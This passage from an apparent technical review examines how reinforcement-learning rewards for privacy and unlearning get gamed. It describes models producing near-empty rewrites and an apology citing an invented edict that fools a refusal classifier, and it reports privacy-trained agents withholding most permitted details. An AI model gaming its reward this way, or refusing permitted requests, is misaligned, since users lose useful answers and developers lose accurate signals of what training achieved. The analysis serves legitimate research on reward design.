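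Final-answer scores can hide this kind of failure. In Huang and colleagues' system, a local model combines the remote model's reply with the original request, so it still has everything the rewriter removed. With Llama-3.1-8B as the local model, the full system scored 94.3 on general requests and 66.7 on medical ones, while the local model alone scored 87.2 and 60.7. A rewriter that sent nothing useful might therefore lower the score by only six or seven points, so the count of essential details is better evidence.

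### Why the rewrites were near-empty rather than empty

An empty string would have been the safest way to avoid a leak, but a rule in the reward gave it −1. The next safest option was a rewrite with a few harmless words, which the rule didn't cover. This is the most likely explanation for the near-empty rewrites, although Huang and colleagues don't propose it and didn't run the experiment without the rule.

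The starting model may have contributed too. An instruction-tuned model asked to rewrite a request will rarely return nothing, so GRPO, run with groups of eight, would have had few empty outputs to reinforce. The KL coefficient was only 0.005, so the KL penalty would have done little to stop a drift towards shorter text once it began.

The −1 rule doesn't explain why training favors short rewrites over good ones, because "Any advice?" and the ideal rewrite both score 1 in the last column of the table. In practice, they differ in the risk of a leak. A policy that keeps the father's illness will sometimes keep the unemployment as well, while a policy that writes a few vague words almost never will. The experiment therefore supports the argument that training favors short answers because they are less likely to leak, even when the reward doesn't depend on length.

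The full reward can still favor worthless text. A row of dots gets 0, which is better than the −1 for a leak. If a rewriter keeps every essential detail but leaks with probability *q*, its average reward is (1 − *q*) − *q*, or 1 − 2*q*, so dots score higher when it leaks more than half the time. For rewrites with a usefulness score of 0.5, the threshold falls to one third. The trained rewriter's leak rate was well below both thresholds, but a weaker model's might not be early in training.

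### An anonymiser that found the same shortcut

Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, come closest to describing an empty output under a privacy reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to rewrite online comments so that another model could not infer the writer's age, income, location or other personal attributes. Without a length limit, they report, the policy learned to produce very short, near-empty rewrites, which leak nothing and score well on privacy. They list this among the failures they encountered during training but give no measurements.

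The reward gives privacy a weight of 0.9 and utility a weight of 0.1. Utility is the average of three scores from a judge model: readability, preservation of meaning, and absence of invented content. A rewrite gets −1 if its utility is below 0.55, or if it is less than half as long or more than twice as long as the original.

The utility floor may not exclude near-empty text, because a two-word rewrite can be perfectly readable and invent nothing. If the judge gave it 1, 0 and 1 on the three scores, its utility would be 0.67, which clears the floor. Its total reward would then be about 0.97, as long as the attacker could infer nothing from it. A faithful rewrite that exposed one attribute in four would get a lower reward. This may be why Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh also needed a length limit, though they don't analyse the case.

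A controlled experiment measured the effect of removing only the floor. The table shows results after three rounds of rewriting, on an ordinary test set and on a harder one where the personal clues are spread through the context.

| | Attributes the attacker inferred | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary set, with floor | 23.4% | 0.730 |
| Ordinary set, no floor | 21.5% | 0.650 |
| Hard set, with floor | 37.7% | 0.773 |
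| Hard set, no floor | 31.3% | 0.677 |

The model's output preserved more privacy and less meaning, but it didn't collapse. The result was much milder than Huang and colleagues', and the experiment was milder too, because it kept the length limit and the small utility term.

Even the full method lost much of the content over repeated rounds. On the ordinary set, its most private rewrites scored 0.982 for readability but only 0.421 for preserving meaning. An older method in the same comparison turned a comment about rent using up a paycheck into the readable but nearly empty sentence "a significant amount of funds is being allocated to a particular area".

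### Agents that withhold too much

A second controlled test comes from Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents*. They simulated assistants that handle messages for their users. In one scenario, Emily has given her assistant David a meeting time and her ID number. A subordinate asks David for both but is entitled only to the time. A small instructor model, Qwen3-4B, reads the situation and advises David's agent on what to share. Wen and colleagues trained the instructor with GRPO under different rewards and tested it on 100 new scenarios.

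| Training reward | Private details protected | Permitted details shared |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 70.0% | 81.6% |
| Privacy only | 97.4% | 48.0% |
| Combined score only | 45.0% | 87.4% |
| Privacy first, then combined score | 94.2% | 80.6% |

With a privacy-only reward, the agent withheld more than half of what it should have shared. It was too cautious, but its messages showed no sign of broken language. The theory predicts this kind of result when the agent is already likely to produce a fluent refusal and unlikely to produce an empty message.

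Wen and colleagues also tested the privacy-only reward without training a model. They used a language model to search for a better system prompt, keeping the prompts that scored well. The resulting prompt protected 98.6% of private details but shared only 45.7% of permitted ones, nearly the same tradeoff as with GRPO. The particular training algorithm therefore can't be the main cause of the withholding. Any method that searches hard for a high privacy score is likely to end up withholding information, because that is the easy way to raise the score.

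The combined score did badly when training used it from the start. With *S* permitted details, of which the agent shares *s*, and *u* private details leaked, the score is

2*s* / (*s* + *u* + *S*).

In a scenario with two permitted and two private details, sharing nothing scores 0, sharing everything scores 0.67, and sharing only the permitted details scores 1. Wen and colleagues attribute the training problem to noisy early rewards. Another possible reason is that an agent that shares everything already gets two thirds of the maximum score and risks losing it by becoming more careful. Wen and colleagues solved the problem by training on privacy alone for 400 steps and then on the combined score for 200. Most of the helpfulness survived or came back, which suggests that this form of over-withholding is reversible.

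A reward can also include a usefulness term that is too weak in practice. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) compares several rewards for training agents, including one from a learned reward model. Training on that reward reduced leaks, but the agents left out needed information in 59% to 70% of cases. According to the paper, this probably happened because the reward model learned to focus far more on leaks than on omissions.

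### Rewarding permitted details

Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, included the usefulness term from the start. Contextual integrity is Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that suits the context. For example, a patient's medical history should be shared with their doctor but not with a restaurant manager taking a booking.

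Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, gives the reward in detail. Each training task has a list of required keywords and a list of restricted ones. The reward is

(share of required keywords present) − (share of restricted keywords present),

or −1 if the output lacks the markers that should surround its reasoning and its answer.

A perfect answer scores 1. An answer that reveals everything scores 0, and so does an empty answer between valid markers. A completely empty output scores −1 because the markers are missing. This reward treats leaks as a matter of degree, unlike Huang and colleagues' reward, so a model can partly offset a leaked detail by including more of what the task needs.

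Lan trained six open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The share of answers with no restricted information rose by 18 to 50 percentage points. The share with all the required information rose for four models and fell by at most about three points for the other two. Mistral-7B improved most, from 38.8% to 89.1% on the first measure and from 67.3% to 82.8% on the second.

The dissertation doesn't test the removal of either half. It does vary their relative weights for Qwen2.5-7B.

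| Weight on required : restricted | No restricted information | All required information |
|---|---|---|
| 4 : 1 | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| 2 : 1 | 78.1% | 76.6% |
| 1 : 1 | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| 1 : 2 | 79.7% | 71.9% |
| 1 : 4 | 82.8% | 68.8% |

Putting more weight on restricted details generally led the model to reveal fewer of them, but the effect on required information was small and irregular. The test set had only 73 examples, so a difference of a few points represents a few answers. With the weighting in the last row, an answer containing all the required details scores worse than an empty one if it also reveals more than a quarter of the restricted details. The model still gave all the required information in 68.8% of its answers, up from 62.5% before training. At least on this task, a fairly small reward for usefulness was enough to keep the model from collapsing into empty answers.

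### Reports of literally empty output

There seems to be no published training run in which a privacy or secrecy reward alone led to empty text or rows of punctuation. The closest reports are two papers, by Huang and colleagues and by Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, that describe near-empty rewrites but include no examples.

The absence of such outputs is weak evidence that they wouldn't occur, because developers tend to block them in advance. Huang and colleagues penalise the empty string, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh require at least half the original length, and Lan's format rule rejects an output with no markers. A more direct test would be to train Huang and colleagues' rewriter on the privacy term alone, without the penalty for empty text, and record the length of every output.

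## Controlled comparison: four rewards for forgetting a person

The privacy experiments tested the effect of removing a reward's usefulness term. In August 2026, Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez ran a broader comparison on unlearning. They trained the same models to forget the same people under four rewards, then examined the answers the models gave under each one.

### How the comparison worked

The models were open chat models from the Qwen2.5-Instruct family, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Balbastre and colleagues chose ten famous people from the RWKU benchmark, including Confucius, Karl Marx, Bruce Lee and Serena Williams. For each person, they held back 20% of the questions for a final audit. All the training questions were about the person to forget, so there were no retain prompts.

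Training used GRPO with eight sampled answers per question and at most 150 updates. Every run used a KL coefficient of 0.04 and trained an adapter, a set of small extra matrices, while the original weights stayed fixed. Neither choice varied, so the study doesn't measure their effects. In theory, a coefficient of 0.04 is weak, because it lets the best possible policy multiply the odds of a clean answer over a leak by exp(1/0.04), or about 70 billion. If a trained model still leaks, the KL penalty is probably not the reason.

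The trainer also weighted every token in a batch equally, as DAPO does, so the length bias of the original GRPO formula can't explain any short answers in these experiments.

Half of the runs began from the original model (a cold start) and half from a warm start. For the warm start, a language model wrote sample answers that moved to a neighbouring topic without naming the person or anything distinctive about them. Balbastre and colleagues trained each model on these until more than 10% of its sampled answers got the maximum score under the strictest of the four rewards. After this light training, the 7B model still leaked in 97.5% of its audit answers and the 0.5B model in 55%.

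With four sizes, four rewards, two starting points and ten people, the experiment had 320 runs, one for each combination.

### The four rewards

The word-matching reward, *F*, comes from PURGE and uses the forbidden phrases that Zaradoukas and colleagues published. *F* is 1 if an answer contains none of the phrases and 0 otherwise.

The anti-refusal reward adds a bonus for answers that don't look like refusals:

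0.4*F* + 0.6*FN*,

where *N* is 1 minus the probability of refusal according to a classifier. The classifier belongs to garak, an open toolkit for testing the security of language models, and its developers trained it on about 19,900 synthetic examples. A clean refusal earns about 0.4, a clean answer about 1, and a detected leak 0.

The refusal reward is the classifier's probability that the answer is a refusal, and it doesn't check for forbidden phrases. Balbastre and colleagues included it as a contrast.

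The rubric reward gives 0 to anything the same classifier labels a refusal. GPT-5.4-nano then answers five yes-or-no questions about each remaining response. The first row that applies sets the reward.

| The judge's finding | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reveals information specific to the person | 0 |
| Still centres on the person or the original question | 0.1 |
| Degenerate avoidance, but with some useful information | 0.2 |
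| Degenerate avoidance with nothing useful | 0 |
| No useful information | 0.4 |
| Useful, but not about the broader topic | 0.6 |
| Useful, on the broader topic, no leak | 1 |

The judge's instructions define "degenerate avoidance" to include apologies, policy boilerplate, vague redirection and generic filler. The definition also covers incoherence, repetition, malformed output and "target-adjacent word salad", meaning jumbled words loosely connected to the person. Of the four rewards, only this one explicitly penalises the kinds of output that language collapse produces.

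The next table applies the formulas to the outputs about Bruce Lee from the start of this report. It assumes that the judge follows its instructions, and that the classifier labels the polite refusal as a refusal but the boilerplate as an ordinary answer.

| Output | Word matching | Anti-refusal | Rubric | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer on the broader topic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
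| Polite refusal | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Policy boilerplate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty string or row of dots | 1 | 0.4 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

The ranges in the last row depend on the classifier's output for text with no content, which Balbastre and colleagues don't report. Under the rubric, a row of dots scores no better than a leak, so a policy gains nothing by switching from leaking to outputting dots. The same switch gained a full point under Huang and colleagues' reward.

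### What each reward produced

For the audit, each trained model answered 60 held-out questions about its person. GPT-5.6-luna, a different model from the one that judged the training answers, then gave each answer six independent yes-or-no labels. The table shows medians across the ten people for the warm-start runs. An answer counts under "Leaks" if it contains any information specific to the person, even if it doesn't name them.

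| Reward and model size | Leaks | Useful on the broader topic | Refusal or avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching, 0.5B and 1.5B | 1–3% | 2–6% | 98–99% |
| Word matching, 3B | 33% | 60% | 73% |
| Word matching, 7B | 50% | 96% | 18% |
| Anti-refusal, all sizes | 31–58% | 91–98% | 20–46% |
| Rubric, all sizes | 1–3% | about 98% | 61–83% |
| Refusal, 0.5B and 1.5B | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Refusal, 3B and 7B | 0–7% | 7–9% | 95–100% |

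With the word-matching reward, the two smallest models stopped leaking but said almost nothing useful, while the 7B model remained informative but leaked in half its answers. A likely reason is that GRPO can only reinforce what the policy samples, and the smaller models were already avoiding more questions when GRPO began. After the warm start, the 0.5B model refused or avoided 40% of audit questions, the 1.5B model 10%, the 3B model 8% and the 7B model none.

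The 7B model's leaks also show a weakness of word lists. Although 50% of its answers leaked, only 35% contained the person's name or a recognisable variant, so any check for the name would have missed some of the leaks.

The anti-refusal term kept the content but greatly increased leakage. In the 0.5B model, leakage was 2.5% under word matching and 57.5% with the extra term. The formula helps explain the increase, because a refusal earns 0.4 while an ordinary answer earns 1 unless it contains a listed phrase. Answering therefore earns more on average unless more than 60% of answers contain one. Even a leak earns 1 if it contains no listed phrase, more than a safe refusal does.

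The rubric was the only reward that combined low leakage with useful answers, and it did so at all four sizes. This is the strongest evidence so far that a usefulness term can prevent refusal collapse while keeping leakage low. However, the rubric's lead in the audit is partly due to overlapping criteria, because the judges in training and in the audit both checked for leaks and useful broad answers. Both judges are GPT models, so they may also make the same mistakes.

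Each combination had only one training seed, and results varied a lot between people. For the 7B model under word matching, leakage for the middle half of the ten people ranged from 14% to 62%. The gap between the rubric and the anti-refusal reward is still wide enough to take seriously, but smaller differences, such as those between neighbouring model sizes, may be noise.

RWKU's own scores would not have shown most of this. At 3B, the anti-refusal reward lowered the benchmark's forget score by 0.217 and the rubric lowered it by 0.218, although the audit found leaks in 45% of the anti-refusal model's answers and 2% of the rubric model's. At 7B, the model trained with word matching seemed to forget more than the one trained with the rubric. RWKU measures word overlap with the correct answer on fill-in-the-blank, direct and adversarial questions. A model that has learned to change the subject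 when asked a long question may still fill in a blank correctly.

### Why the "avoidance" label is misleading

The refusal rate of 61–83% under the rubric mostly reflects how the audit defines "refusal", rather than refusal collapse. The label covers declining to answer, claiming ignorance, generic talk about AI policy and avoiding the topic. A paragraph on taekwondo in reply to a question about Bruce Lee counts as refusal because it avoids the topic. The same paragraph also gets the label for useful information on the broader topic, since an answer can have both labels.

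For the 3B model trained with the rubric reward, a median of 98.3% of answers were useful on the broader topic and a median of 82.5% counted as refusal or avoidance. If both medians describe the same set of answers, at least 81% of those answers had both labels. For the 1.5B model trained with word matching, 99.2% of answers were refusals or avoidance and only 1.7% were useful, which is refusal collapse or something worse.

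The usefulness label can also be misleading. The original models scored about 96% on it while leaking in nearly every answer, so a high score counts in a model's favour only when leakage is low.

### What the audit could have missed

None of the audit's six labels covers gibberish. The label "language drift" means switching from English to another language or mixing the two. Its rate was close to zero almost everywhere, but this doesn't show that the text stayed coherent, because a row of dots would not count as language drift.

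An empty or garbled answer would probably count as avoidance, so the 98–99% for the small models under word matching could include some of these. Balbastre and colleagues report that word matching and the refusal reward generally produced shorter answers than the other two, because a model can refuse or leave things out in a few words. With the anti-refusal reward, answers in several of the smaller models first became shorter, then longer again as the bonus for not refusing took effect. This pattern fits the argument that short answers are the easiest way to stop leaking, but we can't tell from it how many of those answers were readable.

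The audit also checked only the model's most likely answer, without sampling others. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) found that this can make forgetting look far more complete than it is. It measures the expected leakage of the most revealing answer among *k* samples. One model was meant to forget a news story about the renumbering of Polish bus route 666. Its most likely answer was a disclaimer about the BBC and external websites, but the most revealing of 64 sampled answers gave the new number, 669.

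If each sampled answer leaked independently 2% of the time, someone who asked 64 times would have a 73% chance of seeing at least one leak. The rubric's 1–3% therefore describes typical behaviour fairly but is a poor measure of security. Reisizadeh and colleagues mostly tested methods that don't train on the model's own samples. GRPO does, so it may hold up better under repeated sampling, but the audit can't show whether it does.

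### Two ways to fool a classifier

The anti-refusal reward was meant to rule out policy boilerplate, but it failed to catch a 1.5B model's answer about Karl Marx. The answer opens with an apology and cites an "Edict on Maintaining Internet Information Security" as a reason not to discuss him. A reader would recognize this as a refusal, but the garak classifier did not. The answer also contained no forbidden phrases, so it satisfied both parts of the reward.

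Across the cold-start runs at 1.5B, the anti-refusal reward led to a median of 100% refusal or avoidance and no useful content, the same outcome as word matching. With a warm start, the same reward and model size gave useful content in 97.5% of answers. The classifier had the same blind spot in both cases, but the warm-started model had better answers to sample.

The refusal reward had the reverse problem. When asked how Marlon Brando's acting technique had influenced film, a 7B model replied, "This method is transformative." The classifier counted this as a refusal, though it neither declines the question nor claims ignorance. The reply also has almost no content, and it is one of the few published examples of near-empty text from this kind of reward.

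GRPO readily exploits such gaps because it divides each group's rewards by their spread. If seven answers earn the same reward and the eighth earns slightly more, the eighth gets almost the same advantage as if the difference were a hundred times larger. Balbastre and colleagues rounded the classifier's output to two decimal places for this reason. Rounding removes the tiniest fluctuations, but a difference of 0.01 remains.

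The rubric also has gaps. None of its five questions covers factual accuracy, and the judge gave full marks to the answer on taekwondo and martial-arts films despite its factual errors and abrupt ending.

### When no clean answer turns up

Without a warm start, the larger models barely trained. Balbastre and colleagues stopped a run if, on average over its first pass through the data, no more than 5% of groups contained answers with different rewards. This rule stopped every cold-start run at 7B and all but one at 3B. In the remaining 3B run, which used the rubric, the model still leaked in 98% of its answers at the end.

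The cause is what Balbastre and colleagues call policy support, meaning whether the policy gives a wanted answer enough probability to turn up during sampling. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, advises developers to log the share of tied groups from the first step, since GRPO learns nothing from them. Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026), in *ThinkPrior*, give the arithmetic. If each answer succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *G* answers in a group earn the same reward is

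*pᴳ* + (1 − *p*)*ᴳ*.

The experiments required at least 5% of groups to be mixed. With eight answers per group, that means *p* must be at least about 0.64%, so under word matching, a model that gave a clean answer less than about once in 156 tries would fail the test. The original 3B and 7B models answered questions about famous people readily and accurately, which left GRPO with no clean answers to reinforce.

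The warm start changes the numbers a lot. If 10% of answers earn full marks, about 57% of groups contain at least one success and one failure. The true share would be lower if successes clustered on a few easy questions, since uncertainty about *p* always reduces the expected number of mixed groups, as Sha and colleagues show. After a warm start, all ten runs for every reward and size got past the cutoff.

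The rubric needed this help even in the small models. From a cold start, training with the rubric passed the cutoff for five of the ten people at 0.5B and two at 1.5B, while training with each of the other three rewards passed it for all ten at both sizes. Those rewards gave some credit for a refusal or an evasion, whereas the rubric called for a good answer on a neighbouring topic, which the model was much less likely to produce by chance. Developers therefore face a trade-off, because the reward that best describes the behaviour they want is also the most likely to teach the model nothing at first.

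*S-GRPO* (2026) describes the same stall in models that handle both images and text, where strict checks on specialised tasks can give every sampled answer a reward of zero. It addresses this by including supervised examples in the reinforcement learning itself.

A warm start doesn't fix a bad reward, though. The word-matching reward drove the 0.5B and 1.5B models to near-total avoidance from either starting point. The warm start had shown them dozens of useful alternatives, but those scored no higher than an evasion.

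Model size may not fully explain the stalls either. Zaradoukas and colleagues trained Phi-3-Mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, with word matching and no warm start, and it learned. They built the forbidden lists from that model's own answers and had no rule for stopping early. Some of the runs that Balbastre and colleagues stopped early might have started learning later.

### Factuality and fluency moved in opposite directions

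The full results include RWKU's tests of general ability. *RWKU* (2024) defines factuality as a word-overlap score on trivia questions, and fluency as the entropy-based measure of variety used in the PURGE experiments. Neither test involves the person the model is trained to forget. The table gives medians for the smallest and largest models after a warm start.

| | Factuality, 0.5B | Factuality, 7B | Fluency, 0.5B | Fluency, 7B |
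|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start only | 0.201 | 0.428 | 6.53 | 6.95 |
| Word matching | 0.227 | 0.441 | 5.79 | 6.95 |
| Anti-refusal | 0.201 | 0.395 | 6.68 | 7.01 |
| Rubric | 0.176 | 0.328 | 7.05 | 7.18 |
| Refusal | 0.206 | 0.478 | 3.72 | 5.60 |

Models trained with the rubric had the highest fluency and the lowest factuality at all four sizes. The training may have taught them to write vague or inaccurate prose, which would fit the rubric's lack of a question about truth. But the factuality scores could also have fallen because the responses became wordier. The trivia test compares each response with a short reference answer, so extra words lower the score even if the fact is right. The warm-started 3B model scored only 0.170, compared with 0.318 for the 1.5B model, and I find it hard to believe that the larger model had only half as much knowledge. I would put more weight on the change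 in style, but the published scores can't separate the two explanations.

Other abilities held up better. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that leaves no room for wordy answers, the 7B model stayed within 0.004 of its starting score under every reward.

The fall in fluency under the refusal reward is this study's closest result to language collapse. If the entropy is in bits, as its scale suggests, a score of 3.72 corresponds to a text with only about 13 equally common word sequences. The 0.5B model had apparently begun to give very short or repetitive responses to ordinary instructions. Word matching also lowered the same model's score, to 5.79 with a warm start and 4.75 without one.

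A probable cause is that the training included no ordinary questions, so the models could not learn from the reward when not to refuse. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, also rewarded refusal but trained on retain prompts too. On a forget prompt, each word that carried the unwanted knowledge earned −1 and each word typical of a refusal earned +1. On a retain prompt, the signs were reversed. They started from a model that had already learned to refuse, which is a different kind of warm start.

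With GRPO, Xu and colleagues' method cut the forget score of Llama-3-8B from 76.9 to 22.6, while fluency barely changed, from 706.6 to 707.7. Neighbouring knowledge fell from 87.6 to 71.1, so the refusals, or the forgetting, spread to related subjects. The result shows that rewarding refusal doesn't have to ruin ordinary writing. It doesn't prove that the retain prompts preserved fluency, because the method also changed several other things, including adding a term that makes the model less certain at the point where the secret would appear.

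### Grading the leaks

A developer could also tackle the stalls by giving partial credit to answers that leak less. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, published by Zaradoukas and colleagues in July 2026, tests two such rewards against ordinary word matching. The exponential reward is

exp(−*m*/*τ*),

where *m* counts the forbidden phrases in the answer and *τ* controls how harshly the reward falls. The best value in their tests was 0.5, which gives 1 to a clean answer, 0.14 to an answer with one forbidden phrase and 0.02 to an answer with two.

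The other reward weights each phrase by how closely it relates to the person. It applies PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages by their links, to a network that connects phrases with similar meanings. The reward is 1 minus the total weight of the phrases that appear, with a minimum of 0. For Stephen King, mentioning *The Shining* lowers the reward more than mentioning a minor detail of his life. The plain version puts most of the weight on a few phrases, so the best results came from a variant that spreads the weight more evenly.

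*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports results for Phi-3-Mini on 20 people after 1,500 updates, with a KL coefficient of 0.001. Lower scores are better on the forget questions, and higher scores are better on the rest.

| | Original model | Word matching | Exponential | PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget: fill in the blank | 0.657 | 0.372 | 0.379 | 0.346 |
| Forget: direct questions | 0.539 | 0.365 | 0.382 | 0.350 |
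| Forget: adversarial questions | 0.629 | 0.408 | 0.417 | 0.390 |
| Neighbouring facts: fill in the blank | 0.604 | 0.458 | 0.474 | 0.473 |
| Neighbouring facts: direct questions | 0.537 | 0.504 | 0.495 | 0.498 |
| General ability | 0.676 | 0.683 | 0.682 | 0.684 |

The clearest gain was in speed. After 100 updates, the PageRank reward had improved the forget scores by 25.2%, against 13.3% for word matching. By update 500 it had reached 37.1%, which took word matching all 1,500 updates. The final differences between the rewards were small compared with the variation across people (standard deviation mostly 0.14 to 0.22 on the forget questions). The paper says both new rewards consistently beat word matching, but the exponential reward finished slightly behind it on all three forget measures.

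Graded rewards help because they break ties among leaking answers. When all eight answers in a group leak, the one with the fewest or least important forbidden phrases still gets the highest reward. This could get training started in a model that never samples a clean answer, although nobody seems to have tried it on the Qwen models that stalled.

But the extra information concerns only leaks. All three rewards give exactly 1 to a useful paragraph, an apology or an empty string, as long as it contains no forbidden phrases. The exponential reward may even push the model harder towards short answers, since the easiest way to go from five forbidden phrases to one is often to write less. The stable general-ability scores suggest that the models didn't collapse severely, even with such a small KL coefficient. But those scores come from multiple-choice questions on other subjects, and the paper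 doesn't report how often the trained models refused, evaded or wrote nonsense when asked about the person they were meant to forget.

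## Unlearning benchmarks: unreadable answers and lost ability

None of the reinforcement learning experiments so far reported how often a trained model writes gibberish. The best measurements come from studies of older unlearning methods such as gradient ascent, which directly lower the probability of forbidden text instead of scoring the model's own answers.

### Gradient ascent step by step

Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Gradient ascent adjusts them to increase the same loss on the forbidden answer.

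If a model gives "Jeet Kune Do" a probability of 90%, the loss is about 0.1. At 1% it is 4.6, and at one in a million it is 13.8. The probability can shrink towards zero forever, so the loss can grow forever, and training never reaches a point where it is finished. (Papers usually flip the sign and minimise, which is why they describe the loss as having no floor.)

The push also gets stronger as the text disappears. A model computes a score for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. If gradient ascent could adjust the scores directly, with a step size of η, one update would have these effects:

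forbidden token: score falls by η(1 − *p*)
any other token *j*: score rises by η*p*ⱼ

Here *p* is the current probability of the forbidden token and *p*ⱼ is that of the other token. The forbidden token's score falls by 0.1η when its probability is 90% and by 0.99η when its probability is 1%. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in a simple classifier. An example the model had already forgotten still produced an update of roughly constant size, so the model kept moving away from its starting point at a steady rate.

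The formula for the other tokens helps to explain what replaces the forbidden text. Each token's score rises in proportion to its current probability, regardless of its meaning. A token that is slightly ahead therefore gets further ahead, and many updates can concentrate most of the probability on it. In a real network the scores depend on shared weights and can't move this independently, but the pattern is consistent with the endless repetition that gradient ascent often produces. The loss doesn't favour a paragraph about kung fu over a row of dots, because it depends only on the forbidden answer.

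In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) used gradient ascent to try to make OPT-1.3B, a small open model, unlearn harmful answers. After about 200 batches, the loss on those answers had passed 60, which corresponds to a probability of about one in 10²⁶, yet the model still gave harmful replies. This is probably because the loss covers only the exact answers in the training data, and a harmful answer can be worded in many other ways. After about 1,000 batches, the model's replies to the same prompts contained only whitespace. These are among the few published examples of answers that a reader would see as blank.

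Stopping early is difficult to get right. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested gradient ascent on TOFU, the benchmark on which PURGE had changed so little. TOFU has 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors, so researchers can compare an unlearned model with one that never saw the forgotten authors. With 1% of the data to forget, gradient ascent came closest to that comparison model at its sixth update and then got sharply worse. The best moment to stop varied without a clear pattern.

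### A push that fades

Zhang, Lin and colleagues proposed negative preference optimization (NPO) as a gentler replacement. It adapts a method that trains on pairs of answers, one better and one worse, by dropping the better answer and treating the forbidden text as the worse one. Each update then equals the gradient ascent update multiplied by a weight:

*W* = 2π^β / (π^β + π_ref^β)

Here, π is the probability the current model gives the forbidden answer, and π_ref is the probability the original model gave it. The setting β controls how quickly the push fades, and is not the KL coefficient from earlier sections. When training starts, the two probabilities are equal and *W* is 1, so NPO begins exactly like gradient ascent.

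Suppose the forbidden answer has 30 tokens and training has halved the probability of each one. The whole answer is now 2⁻³⁰ times as likely as before, or about one billionth. With β = 0.1, the ratio of π^β to π_ref^β is 1/8, which gives

*W* = (2 × 1/8) / (1 + 1/8) ≈ 0.22.

The push is now about a fifth as strong as under gradient ascent. With β = 1, it would be about two billionths as strong. As β approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

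Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved that a simple logistic model's distance from its starting point grows in proportion to the number of updates under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. NPO therefore slows the drift a lot but doesn't stop it. Late in training, ten times as many updates would multiply the distance by ten under gradient ascent, but add only a fixed amount under NPO.

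NPO also doesn't specify what the model should say instead. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, object that its loss, although bounded, still favours unlikely text, including gibberish. NPO worked best with a retain term, which means ordinary training on answers that the model should keep. With 10% of TOFU to forget, NPO plus a retain term was the only method Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested that made the model forget TOFU's authors convincingly while keeping most of its usefulness.

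Raising the weight of the retain term from 0 to 2 also improved forgetting. Zhang, Lin and colleagues measured forgetting by how closely the model resembled one never trained on the authors, which writes normal sentences with wrong facts. They suspect that the retain term preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes its content. At a weight of 5, forgetting got worse again.

### Readability on questions about a forgotten person

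Zhang and colleagues, a different team, ran the RULE experiments, which tested both methods on prompts about real people from the RWKU benchmark. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had an automated judge rate its answers to forget prompts for readability, helpfulness and truthfulness. In the table, a lower forget score means the model reproduces less of the forbidden information, and higher scores are better in the other columns. The KL term here keeps the model close to the original on retain prompts, whereas GRPO's KL penalty applies to the prompts it trains on.

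| Method | Readability on forget prompts | Forget score | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.0 | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 45.8 | 68.4 | 79.8 |
| Gradient ascent + retain term | 30.4 | 68.8 | 81.4 |
| Gradient ascent + KL term | 39.7 | 66.1 | 75.5 |
| NPO | 39.9 | 40.3 | 75.1 |
| NPO + retain term | 89.7 | 46.3 | 76.5 |
| NPO + KL term | 92.1 | 45.4 | 77.6 |
| RULE with GRPO | 99.6 | 27.7 | 73.7 |

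Gradient ascent halved readability but left most of the knowledge in place, so an unreadable answer doesn't prove that a model has forgotten anything. NPO removed much more knowledge but damaged readability slightly more.

Adding a KL term restored NPO's readability almost completely but reduced forgetting by about five points. Adding it to gradient ascent did not help. The KL term may be able to restore readability only when the push to forget fades during training, as it does in NPO but not in gradient ascent. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because SimNPO, a variant of NPO whose push also fades, reached a readability of only 50.6 with the KL term.

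### RULE's two-branch reward

RULE avoids the problem by training the model to replace the forbidden answer with a refusal. The model first learns to refuse forget prompts in a warm start. Reinforcement learning then uses both forget prompts and boundary prompts, which lie just outside the forbidden subject. Zhang and colleagues made the boundary prompts by having a GPT model swap the name in a forget prompt, for example replacing Stephen King with J.K. Rowling.

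Each branch of the reward has two halves, with equal weights in the experiments:

forget prompt: ½ [answer matches a refusal template] + ½ [answer names the person]

boundary prompt: ½ [answer is not a refusal] + ½ [answer overlaps enough with the original model's answer]

Each bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The next table applies the formulas to four kinds of output.

| Output | Forget prompt | Boundary prompt |
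|---|---|---|
| Refusal that names the person | 1 | 0 |
| Refusal without a name | 0.5 | 0 |
| Informative answer that names the person | 0.5 | 1 |
| Row of dots | 0 | 0.5 |

With equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, a model would average 0.25 if it always wrote dots, 0.5 if it always refused by name, and 0.75 if it answered everything. Nonsense therefore scores the worst of the three, whereas it tied for the best under a disclosure penalty alone.

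The forget branch doesn't check for leaks, though. An answer that names King and lists his novels scores the same as a polite refusal that doesn't mention him. RULE also directly rewards a familiar, fluent kind of sentence, so its high readability is only weak evidence of what a disclosure penalty would do by itself.

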